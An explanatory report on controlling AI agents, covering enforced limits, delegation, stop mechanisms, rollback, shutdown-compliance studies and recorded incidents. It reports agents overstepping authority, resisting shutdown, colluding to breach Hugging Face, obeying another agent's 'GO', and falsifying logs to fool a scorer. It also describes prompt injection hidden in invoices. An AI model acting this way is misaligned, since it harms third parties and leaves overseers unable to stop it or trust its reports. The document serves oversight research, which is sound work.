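Spending and rate limits restrict quantities. South and colleagues advise against giving an agent a credit card number and telling it to stay within a budget. Instead, the booking service can store the card and refuse purchases above a cap. A cap on each purchase isn't enough, because an agent could spend $5,000 under a $50 cap by making a hundred $50 purchases.

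A cap on the total can also fail if several agents spend at once. Suppose $1,000 is left and two agents check the balance at the same moment. Each sees enough money for a $700 purchase, and together they spend $1,400. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving part of the total before issuing a single-use credential.

### An example: read-only access to billing records

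Suppose a company's cloud computing bill has doubled, and a manager asks an agent to find out why. The agent needs to read invoices from suppliers but has no reason to change anything. The table shows how each limit would help.

| Limit | What it would prevent | What it would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction to "only read the billing records"** | Changes by an agent that has the instruction and follows it | Changes by an agent that has lost or misread it |
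| **Read-only credential** | Payments, cancelled subscriptions and altered bank details | Copying suppliers' bank details into a report |
| **Access only to amounts and supplier names** | Reading bank details | Revealing what the company pays each supplier |
| **Sandbox that connects only to the billing service** | Sending records to any other server | Including confidential figures in the report |
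| **Credential that expires after an hour** | Reading the records next week | Any misuse within the hour |
| **Cap of 500 records** | Copying the whole database | Reading one record that the task doesn't require |

The cap has to apply to the total number of records, not just the speed. A limit of 60 records a minute would still let the agent read 3,600 in an hour.

Read-only access also protects less than it seems to, because it doesn't stop an agent from releasing the data it reads. The sandbox partly prevents this. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish permission to read data from confinement, which means letting a program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. They compare confinement to giving a tax adviser your income figures without letting the adviser pass them to a company that compiles mailing lists.

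The limits work better in combination. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to send every supplier's bank details to an outside address. This is a confused deputy problem, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as someone tricking an agent with valid credentials into misusing them. The manager's written instruction might not stop the agent from complying. But if the agent can read only names and amounts, it has no bank details to send, and if it runs in the sandbox, it cannot reach the outside address.

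None of these limits would prevent a wrong answer. Without breaking any of them or changing anything in the billing system, the agent could mistakenly report that a supplier had charged twice, and the manager might then withhold a payment the company owed.

### Narrowing authority when agents delegate

An outside service can respect the limits on an agent's authority only if it knows what they are. South and colleagues propose a way to tell it, which they call authenticated delegation. They build on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a calendar application, for example, read a user's flight bookings from an airline. Their scheme uses three linked tokens:

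- The ID token identifies the user.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token specifies what the user has authorised the agent to do and when that authority expires.

The user signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens. A service can therefore check who granted the authority, and to which agent, before it allows an action.

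This would help with the example of the company that privately capped its agent's orders at $5,000. A supplier who read the cap in the delegation token could refuse the $8,000 order, and would have a weaker claim that the agent appeared to have authority to place it. But the token shows only that the user granted the authority, not that the user understood what they were granting.

When one agent delegates to another, the rule that authority never grows along the chain means that:

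permissions of sub-agent ⊆ permissions of agent ⊆ permissions of user

An agent could obey this rule and still pass on everything it has, so Tomašev and colleagues would limit each sub-agent to the resources and operations its subtask needs. A sub-agent might be allowed to read only certain rows of a database, or to run one function but not change it.

South and colleagues suggest how agents that communicate in ordinary language could agree on such limits. In their example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation of its authority, such as read-only access to the amounts and vendor names in one dataset. The first agent or the user then approves and records this interpretation.

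The same step could catch the mistake of dropping the word "local" from an instruction about old branches. If the sub-agent replied "delete access to all branches untouched since January, including those on the server", the user could correct the error.

The rule about subsets isn't enough to limit total spending. An agent with a $1,000 limit could give five sub-agents $1,000 each. No sub-agent would have a higher limit than the first agent, but together they could spend $5,000. The agent must divide its budget among them, or they must all draw on one shared budget.

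An agent that can use a database safely may still be unable to judge which other agents to trust with it. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate "meta-permissions" that govern which permissions an agent may pass on. They also want the system to cancel credentials along the whole chain of delegation if an agent behaves suspiciously, because its sub-agents could otherwise keep using the authority it gave them.

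Limits are harder to enforce across organisations. A company can govern all the agents in its own system, but Reid and colleagues find that it loses many controls when its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. A delegation token marked "read-only" doesn't protect anything if the other organisation's software ignores it.

### What happens when an agent loses its limits

Ying and colleagues tested how much stated limits matter when software doesn't enforce them. They gave five language models routine work in 16 simulated domains, such as managing email, buying supplies and maintaining databases. Every task was legitimate and nobody gave malicious instructions. The agent could always finish safely, if necessary by reporting that it was blocked or asking for approval. The simulator that ran the tools recorded whether an unauthorised action had taken effect.

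The first study used six of the domains and varied three factors separately:

- **Goal pressure:** the agent either did or didn't have an urgent reason to finish, such as an imminent release.
- **Missing constraints:** the agent either kept its full instructions or, partway through, received a summary that kept the goal and progress but omitted the prohibitions.
- **Opportunity:** after the permitted steps, the simulator either did or didn't offer a tool that would let the agent exceed its authority.

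Ying and colleagues ran each of the eight combinations five times per model and domain, for a total of 1,200 runs. The table combines the runs with and without goal pressure, so each row covers 300.

| Constraints | Unauthorised action | Runs with an unauthorised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Unavailable | 0% |
| Visible | Available | 9.3% |
| Missing | Unavailable | 0% |
| Missing | Available | 55.0% |

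The two zeros follow from the design, because an agent can't take an unauthorised action if none is available. The informative comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Goal pressure had a smaller effect, raising the rate from 49.3% to 60.7% when the constraints were missing and the action was available, though one of the five models had a slightly lower rate under pressure.

The second study used the other ten domains and always combined pressure, missing constraints and an available unauthorised action. The agent exceeded its authority in 62% of 250 runs. Across domains, the rate ranged from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back production software. Across models, it ranged from 30% to 92%.

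Ying and colleagues then repeated these 250 runs with the constraints left in place, and the rate fell to 0%. Given the number of runs, the true rate for these tasks could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The last study tested whether compaction itself was to blame. In 100 new runs across four of the ten domains, the agent received a summary that kept the constraints, and the rate was 0%. The comparison rate of 87%, for summaries that dropped the constraints, comes from the second study's runs in the same four domains, which were among those with the highest rates. The new result is that an agent can work safely from a summary that keeps the constraints.

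In the rollback task, the agent was allowed to prepare a plan but needed the release owner's approval to carry it out. A preliminary check failed. The summary without constraints described the objective as recovering the production system and mentioned that a direct rollback was available. Given this summary, the agent carried out the rollback on its next turn. When the summary also included the constraints, the same model asked for approval.

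The first summary therefore omitted a prohibition and also replaced the objective of preparing a plan with the broader one of recovering the system. An employee who received only that summary might have acted as the agents did. The high rates show that agents often act on a misleading account of their task, not that they ignore limits they know about.

Some models handled the missing limits better than others. In one task, the agent was supposed to recommend what to do about abusive accounts but not suspend them. The summary omitted the prohibition and described the accounts as ready for enforcement. One model suspended five accounts, while another asked the policy lead first. The model that asked was the best of the five models, but it still exceeded its authority in 30% of runs in the second study.

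Reading the agents' messages would not have reliably caught these failures, because the messages stayed confident in tone and gave no sign that a constraint was missing. In one run, the agent reported that it was holding back a software release and then published it on the next turn.

Restoring the stated limits prevented every violation in the ten later domains, where the unauthorised action was always available. In the first six domains, removing the opportunity to act necessarily prevented every violation. For the rollback, the harness could keep the instruction to wait in every summary, or the production system could block a rollback until the person in charge approved it. Ying and colleagues recommend that harnesses preserve the agent's authority, prohibitions, stopping conditions and confirmation requirements when they compress the rest of the history.

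However, in 28 runs in the first six domains (the 9.3%), the agent broke a rule it could still see. The published totals imply that all 28 came from one task, recovering a missing research file, because that task had 78 violations and at most 50 can have come from runs with missing constraints. The agent was allowed to use only its own lab's resources and had to report the task as blocked if they weren't enough. With this rule in view, two models broke it in all ten of their runs, a third broke it in eight of ten, and the other two never did.

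This may be because obeying the rule meant giving up on the file, whereas in many other tasks the agent could finish a draft or a plan and wait for approval. The rule also required the agent to work out who owned a resource, which may be harder than following "do not delete any message". All 28 violations happened with the written rule in place, and removing the opportunity to break it would have prevented them.

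The experiments also used simulated tools, and the five models included few of the most capable ones. Ying and colleagues removed the constraints on purpose, so the results don't show how often ordinary compaction drops them. Suppose it dropped an important rule in 2% of long runs, and an unauthorised action was available in 10% of those. If the agent then took the action 62% of the time, it would do so in only about one long run in 800. Nobody knows whether those invented percentages are realistic.

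### The cost of tight limits

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that the risk from an agent depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards such as auto mode mainly make failure less likely, while enforced limits mainly reduce the damage. Enforced limits also let people estimate the worst case from what the agent can reach, without knowing how good its judgement is.

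Tight limits also sometimes block legitimate work. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent with broad access has a 0.1% chance per task of causing $50,000 of damage, an expected loss of $50 per task. Tight limits reduce the possible damage to $500, but they interrupt one task in 20, and each interruption costs $40 in staff time. The expected cost is then $2.50 per task, so the limits are worth having. But if the worst accident under broad access would cost only $1,000, broad access would be cheaper, at $1 per task.

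Limits also take work to set up and maintain. South and colleagues warn that formal policies can become long and complicated, and that each system may need its own. Even a standard sandbox can need some setup. On Linux, for example, Anthropic's requires two additional packages. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that for short, low-stakes tasks, an elaborate delegation procedure could take more effort than the task is worth.

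If limits are too inconvenient, people may avoid them by granting an agent broader access than it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend making protection easy to use so that people apply it routinely and correctly. Users should also be able to find out what a limit does. Willison (2026) complains that the makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. Enforced limits can also fail when someone misconfigures them, as happened in some of the recorded cases.

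However, a well-designed limit can save effort. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before every action inside the sandbox. The figure doesn't measure accidents, but fewer prompts would leave people more attention for requests to act outside the sandbox.

Relying on the model's judgement avoids much of this maintenance and lets the agent respond to situations that no policy covers. But mistakes can then affect everything the agent has access to, and that access tends to grow as agents become more useful. Anthropic now routinely gives its agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it says it would have rejected outright a year earlier. It also argues that not using agents now means giving up more than it did before. When an agent has wider access, more depends on whether it follows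 its written instructions.

A sensible compromise is to use software to enforce limits on actions that would be hard to reverse, and to use words for limits that depend on distinctions software can't make. In the branch example, the agent could start out unable to delete anything on the server. If it found 14 old branches, 3 of which had changed that week, the user could grant a temporary credential that allowed it to delete only the other 11. The user would still have to know, or ask, whether a colleague needed any of them.

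## Can an agent be stopped in time?

If a mistake gets past an agent's limits and the approval prompts, someone has to stop the agent before it does damage, or undo the damage afterwards.

### What a stop leaves running

People can stop an agent at the harness, which can end a run whatever the model outputs, or at any service the agent depends on. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for stopping dangerous technology, distinguishes between a hard stop, which revokes a system's identity and authorisations, and a soft stop, which takes away its permissions or tools.

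| Way of stopping | What it stops | What it can leave running or in place |
|---|---|---|
| **Interrupting a turn** | The current command and the steps that would have followed | Background programs, sub-agents on other machines, scheduled jobs |
| **Ending the process** | The harness, so the model's tool calls no longer run | Jobs the agent has submitted to other computers |
| **Revoking credentials** | New requests to the services those credentials open | Work on local files, and sessions that stay valid until they expire |
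| **Cutting network access** | New communication with other machines | Local work, and requests that other machines have already received |
| **Step or spending budget** | The run, once it reaches the cap | Anything harmful below the cap, and sub-agents with budgets of their own |
| **Halt after repeated denials** | A run whose actions a safeguard keeps blocking | A run whose harmful actions the safeguard allows |
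| **Rollback** | Nothing, but it restores an earlier state | Messages, payments and other effects outside the restored system |

Budgets and denial limits, like the ones in auto mode, work even if nobody is watching. If an agent takes a step every 3 seconds, a cap of 50 steps ends its run after two and a half minutes. However, the cap also ends good runs, and a harmful deletion may happen before the cap is reached, for example at step 4.

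Suppose an agent cleaning up branches starts a sub-agent on another machine, sets up a nightly job that deletes any branch older than 90 days, and emails the team a list of what it deleted. The user then cancels the run. The sub-agent may keep running, nobody can recall the email, and at 2 a.m. the job will delete more branches even if no agent is running. Revoking the agent's credential would stop the job only if the job uses that credential. To stop everything, the user needs a list of what the agent has started. The harness should keep that list, because the agent may lose track of it after compaction.

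### The timing condition

A stop prevents an irreversible effect only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(halt) < *t*(first irreversible effect)

where all the times run from the agent's first wrong step.

If an agent acts every 3 seconds and its reviewer notices a problem after 5 minutes, the agent has already taken 100 actions. If the reviewer then takes a minute to decide and the stop takes 6 seconds to work, the agent takes another 22.

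How much this matters depends on what the actions are. In Anthropic's usage data, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. If each of the first 100 actions independently had that chance, the probability of at least one irreversible action before the reviewer noticed would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

To keep it below 5%, the reviewer would have to notice, decide and halt within 6 actions, or 18 seconds. These numbers are only illustrative, because an agent deleting things takes irreversible actions much more often than one writing code.

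The hardest part of stopping an agent is often noticing that something has gone wrong. In the 95 failed runs Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation in only 31%, and no response removed the faulty state. Software can detect problems faster than people can. Perez cites an experiment in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. For an agent that acts every 3 seconds, that is about 11 seconds of warning. A program could halt the agent that quickly, but a person would barely have time to read the alert. Slowing the agent down also helps, because at one action every 30 seconds it would take only 10 actions in the first 5 minutes of a person's review.

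People may also notice a problem and still not stop it. Perez describes a fatal accident in February 2026 at a Massachusetts station, where riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button. The hazard was visible and using the button took no expertise, whereas someone watching an agent may have to work out whether anything is wrong and whether they are allowed to interrupt a colleague's work.

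### Checking before or afterwards

An irreversible action can take effect almost as soon as it starts. If a delete command takes one second and a reviewer learns of it from the result, *t*(notice) is at least as long as the time to the irreversible effect, so the timing condition fails however quickly the reviewer decides. Holding the action until a person or a program has checked it solves this problem.

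For a reversible action, the deadline for intervening is the moment when people can no longer undo it. If an agent deletes a branch and the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days, a reviewer who notices after 5 minutes has plenty of time to restore it.

Cost is another reason to check actions beforehand mainly when mistakes would be expensive and permanent. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong and checking an action beforehand costs 50 cents of someone's time. If a mistake costs $5 to undo, the expected cost of mistakes is 5 cents per action, so a check costs ten times what it could save. If a mistake is permanent and costs $2,000, the expected cost is $20 per action. Even a reviewer who caught only 14% of the mistakes, about the rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, would prevent an expected $2.80 in losses with each 50-cent check.

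It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- There is a full record of the earlier state.
- Whoever has to restore that state already has the authority to do so, without needing someone else to step in.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A deleted branch can meet all three if the server has a copy and the user is allowed to restore it. An email to a customer does not meet the last one, even if the sender can delete it from the customer's inbox.

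Waghmare and Sufi gave draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that can change something, 115 received the hardest-to-undo label. The labels are uncertain. When one author reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI, only 75 ratings matched, and most of the others were higher. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool, so it is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%.

Sorting actions by reversibility may not reduce interruptions much. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs that involved no attack. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about one call in five. A simpler rule, based on whether a call reads or writes data, would have required it 1,895 times. Their rules are cautious, since they treat any unrecognised call as impossible to undo and also require approval for actions whose effects people can mostly make up for.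 A company would need better information about its own tools to cut interruptions much further.

An agent can also make a later action irreversible. Deleting an old backup harms nobody at the time, but it makes the next mistaken deletion permanent. Actions that remove backups or shorten how long a server keeps deleted files therefore need a check beforehand too.

### Stopping halfway

Halting an agent midway can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is running a database migration that splits the single name field in a million customer records into separate fields for first and last names, and someone halts it after 400,000 records. The old version of the company's software can't read the converted records and the new version can't read the others, so neither works. Chemical plants have a similar problem, as Perez notes, because an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that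 the operators wanted to prevent. Operators have to shut a plant down in a planned order.

A database transaction groups changes so that they take effect together or not at all. If someone stops it midway, the database discards the partial work. For a job too large for one transaction, the agent can convert the records in batches and save a checkpoint after each. If it converts 1,000 records a second in batches of 5,000, it reaches the next checkpoint within 5 seconds, and this wait counts towards *t*(halt). The agent must also keep the old name field until the end, so that the old software still works wherever the migration stops.

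A single database transaction can't cover work across several organisations, such as booking a flight, paying for a hotel and telling a client about the trip. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that adapt a 1987 design called a saga. Each step has a compensating action, and if the work fails, the system runs these actions in reverse order. For the trip, it would send the client a correction, then cancel the hotel, then the flight. Another system saves a checkpoint for each limited transaction and keeps a list of executed actions for an "undo agent" to reverse. *POLAR*'s own system works out the recovery steps before an action runs, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. But compensating actions don't necessarily undo every effect, since the airline may keep a fee and the client has already read the message.

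Stopping an agent safely sometimes requires its cooperation. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a standard signal that a server can send to ask a running agent to halt. The agent should then take only the minimal step needed to leave things in a safe state, and report what it has done and why it stopped. It must not treat unfinished work as a reason to continue.

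This leaves some room for abuse or error, because the agent decides what the minimal step is. An agent partway through the migration could claim that the only safe state is a finished one and convert the other 600,000 records. It is safer to define the stopping points in advance and have the harness end the process if the agent doesn't reach one within, say, 10 seconds. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to halt in a safe state, but Perez objects that it doesn't specify what counts as one.

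### What rollback can't restore

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes three kinds of rollback: undoing changes to what an agent has stored, undoing a partly finished task, and undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions. Rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and rollback of outside effects was rarer still.

Restoring only the agent can make things worse. If an agent pays a supplier and the harness then returns it to a checkpoint from before the payment, the payment still stands but is missing from the agent's history. Wang and colleagues report that agents restored in this way can pay again. Conventional software prevents repeated payments by attaching a unique key to each request, so the payment service can recognise duplicates. But an agent's model writes the request again, and the new key may not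 match the old one. The harness therefore needs its own record of payments already sent.

*AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together, so that the agent doesn't act on mistaken beliefs about its files. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts, so the agent can avoid repeating the mistake that led to the rollback. Many faults would otherwise recur. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

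A rollback can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, added edits from someone else, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's change, which erased the other person's edits. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in a different paragraph from the agent's, but overlapping edits needed another solution. In a similar test, deleting a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then looked the same as before the agent started, so a simple comparison would not have revealed the lost row.

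### Do models stop when told to?

How a model responds when told to stop matters when the harness only passes on the request, when the request comes from a service the agent is using, or when the agent has to bring its work to a safe end. "The Off-Switch Game" analyses why an agent might refuse to stop, and researchers have since measured how often models do refuse.

In 2025, Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems anyway. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Grok 4 was told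 that this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction", its rate also fell to 2%.

Perez reports that models were also more likely to resist when the instruction appeared in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. That is worrying because the system prompt is supposed to take priority over the user's message and is where a developer would naturally put such a rule.

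*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a reply by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. The researchers built a similar test in which shutdown would prevent the model from submitting its answers. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, so their rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

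| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| **No advance instruction about shutdown** | 7% |
| **Told in advance to comply** | 84% |
| **Told that shutdown has priority, and how to comply** | 100% |
| **Also told that a newer model will replace it** | 100% |

With the last two sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. When the shutdown came after the maths task instead of during it, all three models complied without any clarification.

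This is good evidence that a strong survival drive did not cause the resistance. If it had, the threat of replacement should have made some difference. But Google DeepMind accepts that the results don't rule out a mild preference for survival, and doesn't claim that its instructions would work elsewhere. Palisade's own clarified instructions worked less well, even in Google DeepMind's test. The models may also have realised that the situation was artificial, as Gemini's reasoning sometimes suggested.

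A commenter on the reply objected that people have long worried about agents resisting shutdown in order to finish a task, because shutdown interferes with almost any task. On this view, clearer instructions only fix one case at a time. The objection is a fair warning about future agents, but it doesn't make these experiments evidence of a general drive to survive. Thorstad adds that Palisade studied a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that the problem was largely limited to one of thirteen models once the instructions were clarified.

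Later experiments gave agents more ordinary work. Munirathinam asked agents to check the health of a server and sent a halt request after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the request when it appeared in the output of a command, and always acknowledged it but still finished the task when it appeared as a message in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs with the request in the command output. In a further test with six models, agents obeyed the request in 28 of 120 runs (23%), while a harness that ended the run as soon as the signal appeared stopped all 120. As Munirathinam says, the harness stopped every run because it was designed to, so its result is not evidence about the models, several of which were already old.

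The largest follow-up suggests that current models comply much more often. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran 63,000 tests on seven models, inserting shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorised operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers.

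Without the signature check, the results on the command-line tasks were much worse. Biyani and colleagues also planted false shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read, again without giving the agents a way to check them. The correct response to these requests was to keep working.

| Model | Ignored or postponed a real request, with check | Ignored or postponed a real request, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
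|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Agents that were hard to fool also tended to ignore their real operator, so a low rate of resistance isn't enough to make an agent controllable. Perez mentions an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files because a stranger posing as its owner told it to. Giving agents a reliable way to check who is asking helps with both problems.

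Confirming a stop request doesn't eliminate failures to comply. In the sessions with real developers, 61% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request. Some models explained that the task took priority or that they had nearly finished. One model hurried when it was told to stop and warned that the budget was running out. On the command-line tasks, the most common explanation was that the request looked suspicious. These explanations fit confusion about priorities and authority better than a wish to survive, but a model's stated reason may not be the real cause.

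Biyani and colleagues measured how models respond to a request to stop, not whether an operator could have stopped them by force. Their benchmark tests also never executed the commands that the models proposed. Even so, small failure rates matter when a company has to stop many agents at once. At 1.4%, about 14 of 1,000 agents would not stop when asked. In most of the benchmark failures, models kept working on the task instead of openly refusing, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss most failures.

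### Can organisations stop their agents?

An October 2026 survey suggests that few organisations can stop an agent without human help. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that Salt Labs surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, and only 17.5% said they could automatically stop an agent that started behaving unexpectedly. Most could intervene only manually or by taking the application offline, which also stops any legitimate work that depends on it.

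Only 12.5% of organisations in the survey could consistently trace an agent's full path, from the first instruction through every other agent and tool to the result. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what an agent had done the day before. About half had confirmed or suspected at least one unintended, unexpected or unauthorised action by an agent in the past year.

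Salt Labs belongs to Salt Security, which sells products for securing agents and so benefits if companies think they are unprepared. The results are respondents' own assessments, and "unexpected" covers much more than harmful behaviour. Not every organisation needs an automatic stop. If an agent only drafts reports that someone reads before using them, stopping it by hand is probably fast enough.

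Perez's study of 1,213 cases of harm from a public database of AI incidents offers some independent support. In about 80% of the cases, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked anyone with clear authority to intervene. Two language models classified the incidents, and many of the cases did not involve agents, so the 80% is not an estimate of how often people fail to stop an agent.

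Tracing may be the more urgent problem, because people can't stop what they don't know about. A company could cancel the branch-cleaning agent within seconds and still lose branches every night until someone found the scheduled job.

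## How the criteria sort recorded cases

Six recorded cases can test whether the five criteria are useful in practice. They range from a huge job that went well to an attack on another company. The table answers the same questions about each case. Most of the answers come from whoever built or ran the agent, and they have an interest in how the events are portrayed. Outside investigators saw much of the evidence for themselves only in the Hugging Face case.

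| Case | What the principal authorised | Was the limit stated and enforced? | Who noticed, and when | Stopped in time? | Who answered for it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bun port** (May 2026) | Translating a whole program | Some limits at the start, more during the run, in both words and software | The engineer, during the run | Yes | The engineer and his team | 19 known faults, all fixed |
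| **Meta's Muse** (September 2026) | Accepting offers, under an "Always" setting | No, the user only assumed a limit | The user, afterwards | No | Meta, which promised a clearer prompt | An offer accepted unseen and an address disclosed |
| **Replit** (July 2025) | Building an application, with a freeze on changes | Stated but not enforced | The user, afterwards | No, but he restored the data | Replit | A production database deleted |
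| **Anthropic's evaluations** (found July 2026) | Attacking fictional targets | No limit on where to look, and a network left open by mistake | Anthropic, about three months after the earliest case | No, though one model stopped itself late | Anthropic | Entry to three organisations' systems |
| **Medicare portal** (June 2026) | Researching public statistics | Permission didn't cover the files, but nothing kept the agent out | OpenAI, in August | No | OpenAI | Non-public files opened |
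| **Hugging Face** (July 2026) | Solving test problems, alone and offline | Stated and enforced, but the barriers failed | Hugging Face first, OpenAI a week later | No | OpenAI | Code run on 41 servers, private data taken |

### A million lines under one engineer

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 agent workflows running over 11 days, with about 64 agents working at the peak. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was writing about his own employer's model.

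Nobody could have approved each step, because in the busiest hour the agents saved changes 695 times, about once every five seconds. The finished port added just over a million lines. Reading them at one line a second, without sleeping, would take almost 12 days, longer than the agents took to write them.

Sumner spent about three hours working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448. Two other agents, instructed to find faults, reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it. Sumner read the output as it came in, and when something went wrong he usually corrected the workflow rather than the code.

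About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code began setting aside or discarding each other's unsaved work. Sumner had the workflow forbid the commands responsible and split the agents among four separate copies. Later, some agents took a request to get the code compiling as permission to replace troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He gave the reviewing agents a rule for rejecting such workarounds, which stopped appearing within a few hours. Some of Bun's tests write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes, and for those he wanted stronger isolation than instructions to the agents could provide. He had the operating system cap the memory and processing power the tests could use, but the machine still crashed several times.

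The port as a whole was delegation by all five criteria. Sumner noticed the discarded work, the damage stayed inside the port, and the agents changed their behaviour when he corrected them. He merged the code only after the full test suite had passed on six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. A strict version of the authority view might still count the discarded work as a small loss of control, since Sumner would hardly have authorised it if asked.

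The evidence for the outcome is mainly Sumner's own account. He counts 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed, but there may be others in the million lines of code, which nobody has read in full. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun inside his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the port was already in everyday use.

The case was also unusually favourable because Bun had a test suite that makes over a million checks, written before any agent worked on the code, so software could verify most of what Sumner wanted. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a shared server has no comparable set of tests.

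### Seven hundred agents and Hugging Face

The other clear case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet.

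About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had authorized, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and accessed a limited amount of internal data.

Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway. One objected to harming real infrastructure until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. The second agent had no authority over Hugging Face's servers, so it could not authorise the attack. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in. A few declined, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

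Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and cut the agents off on 13 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion and, on 16 July, announced an attack by an autonomous agent without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day.

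OpenAI staff could have looked sooner. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, according to the technical report, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff took a compromised internal system offline after an outage, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

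OpenAI could therefore have ended the runs at any point, so it was in control throughout if being able to stop them is enough. It fails the stricter test of whether people could notice and act before the damage was done, because the alarm came eight days after the break-in began. Stopping the models took more time even after the alarm. OpenAI reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, then found and shut down another version on 29 July.

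OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This probably overstates how well the system would have worked, because OpenAI has since used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. The system also did not cover these tests at the time. Under new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the pace Hugging Face recorded, an agent could take about 150 more actions in that time. A 30-minute limit is far better than eight days, but it is still slow if an early action is irreversible.

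In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, the agents also falsified records of their actions. The cases METR noticed were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer rather than any human, but supervisors still need to be able to rely on the logs they read.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information. Three investigators had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of the model.

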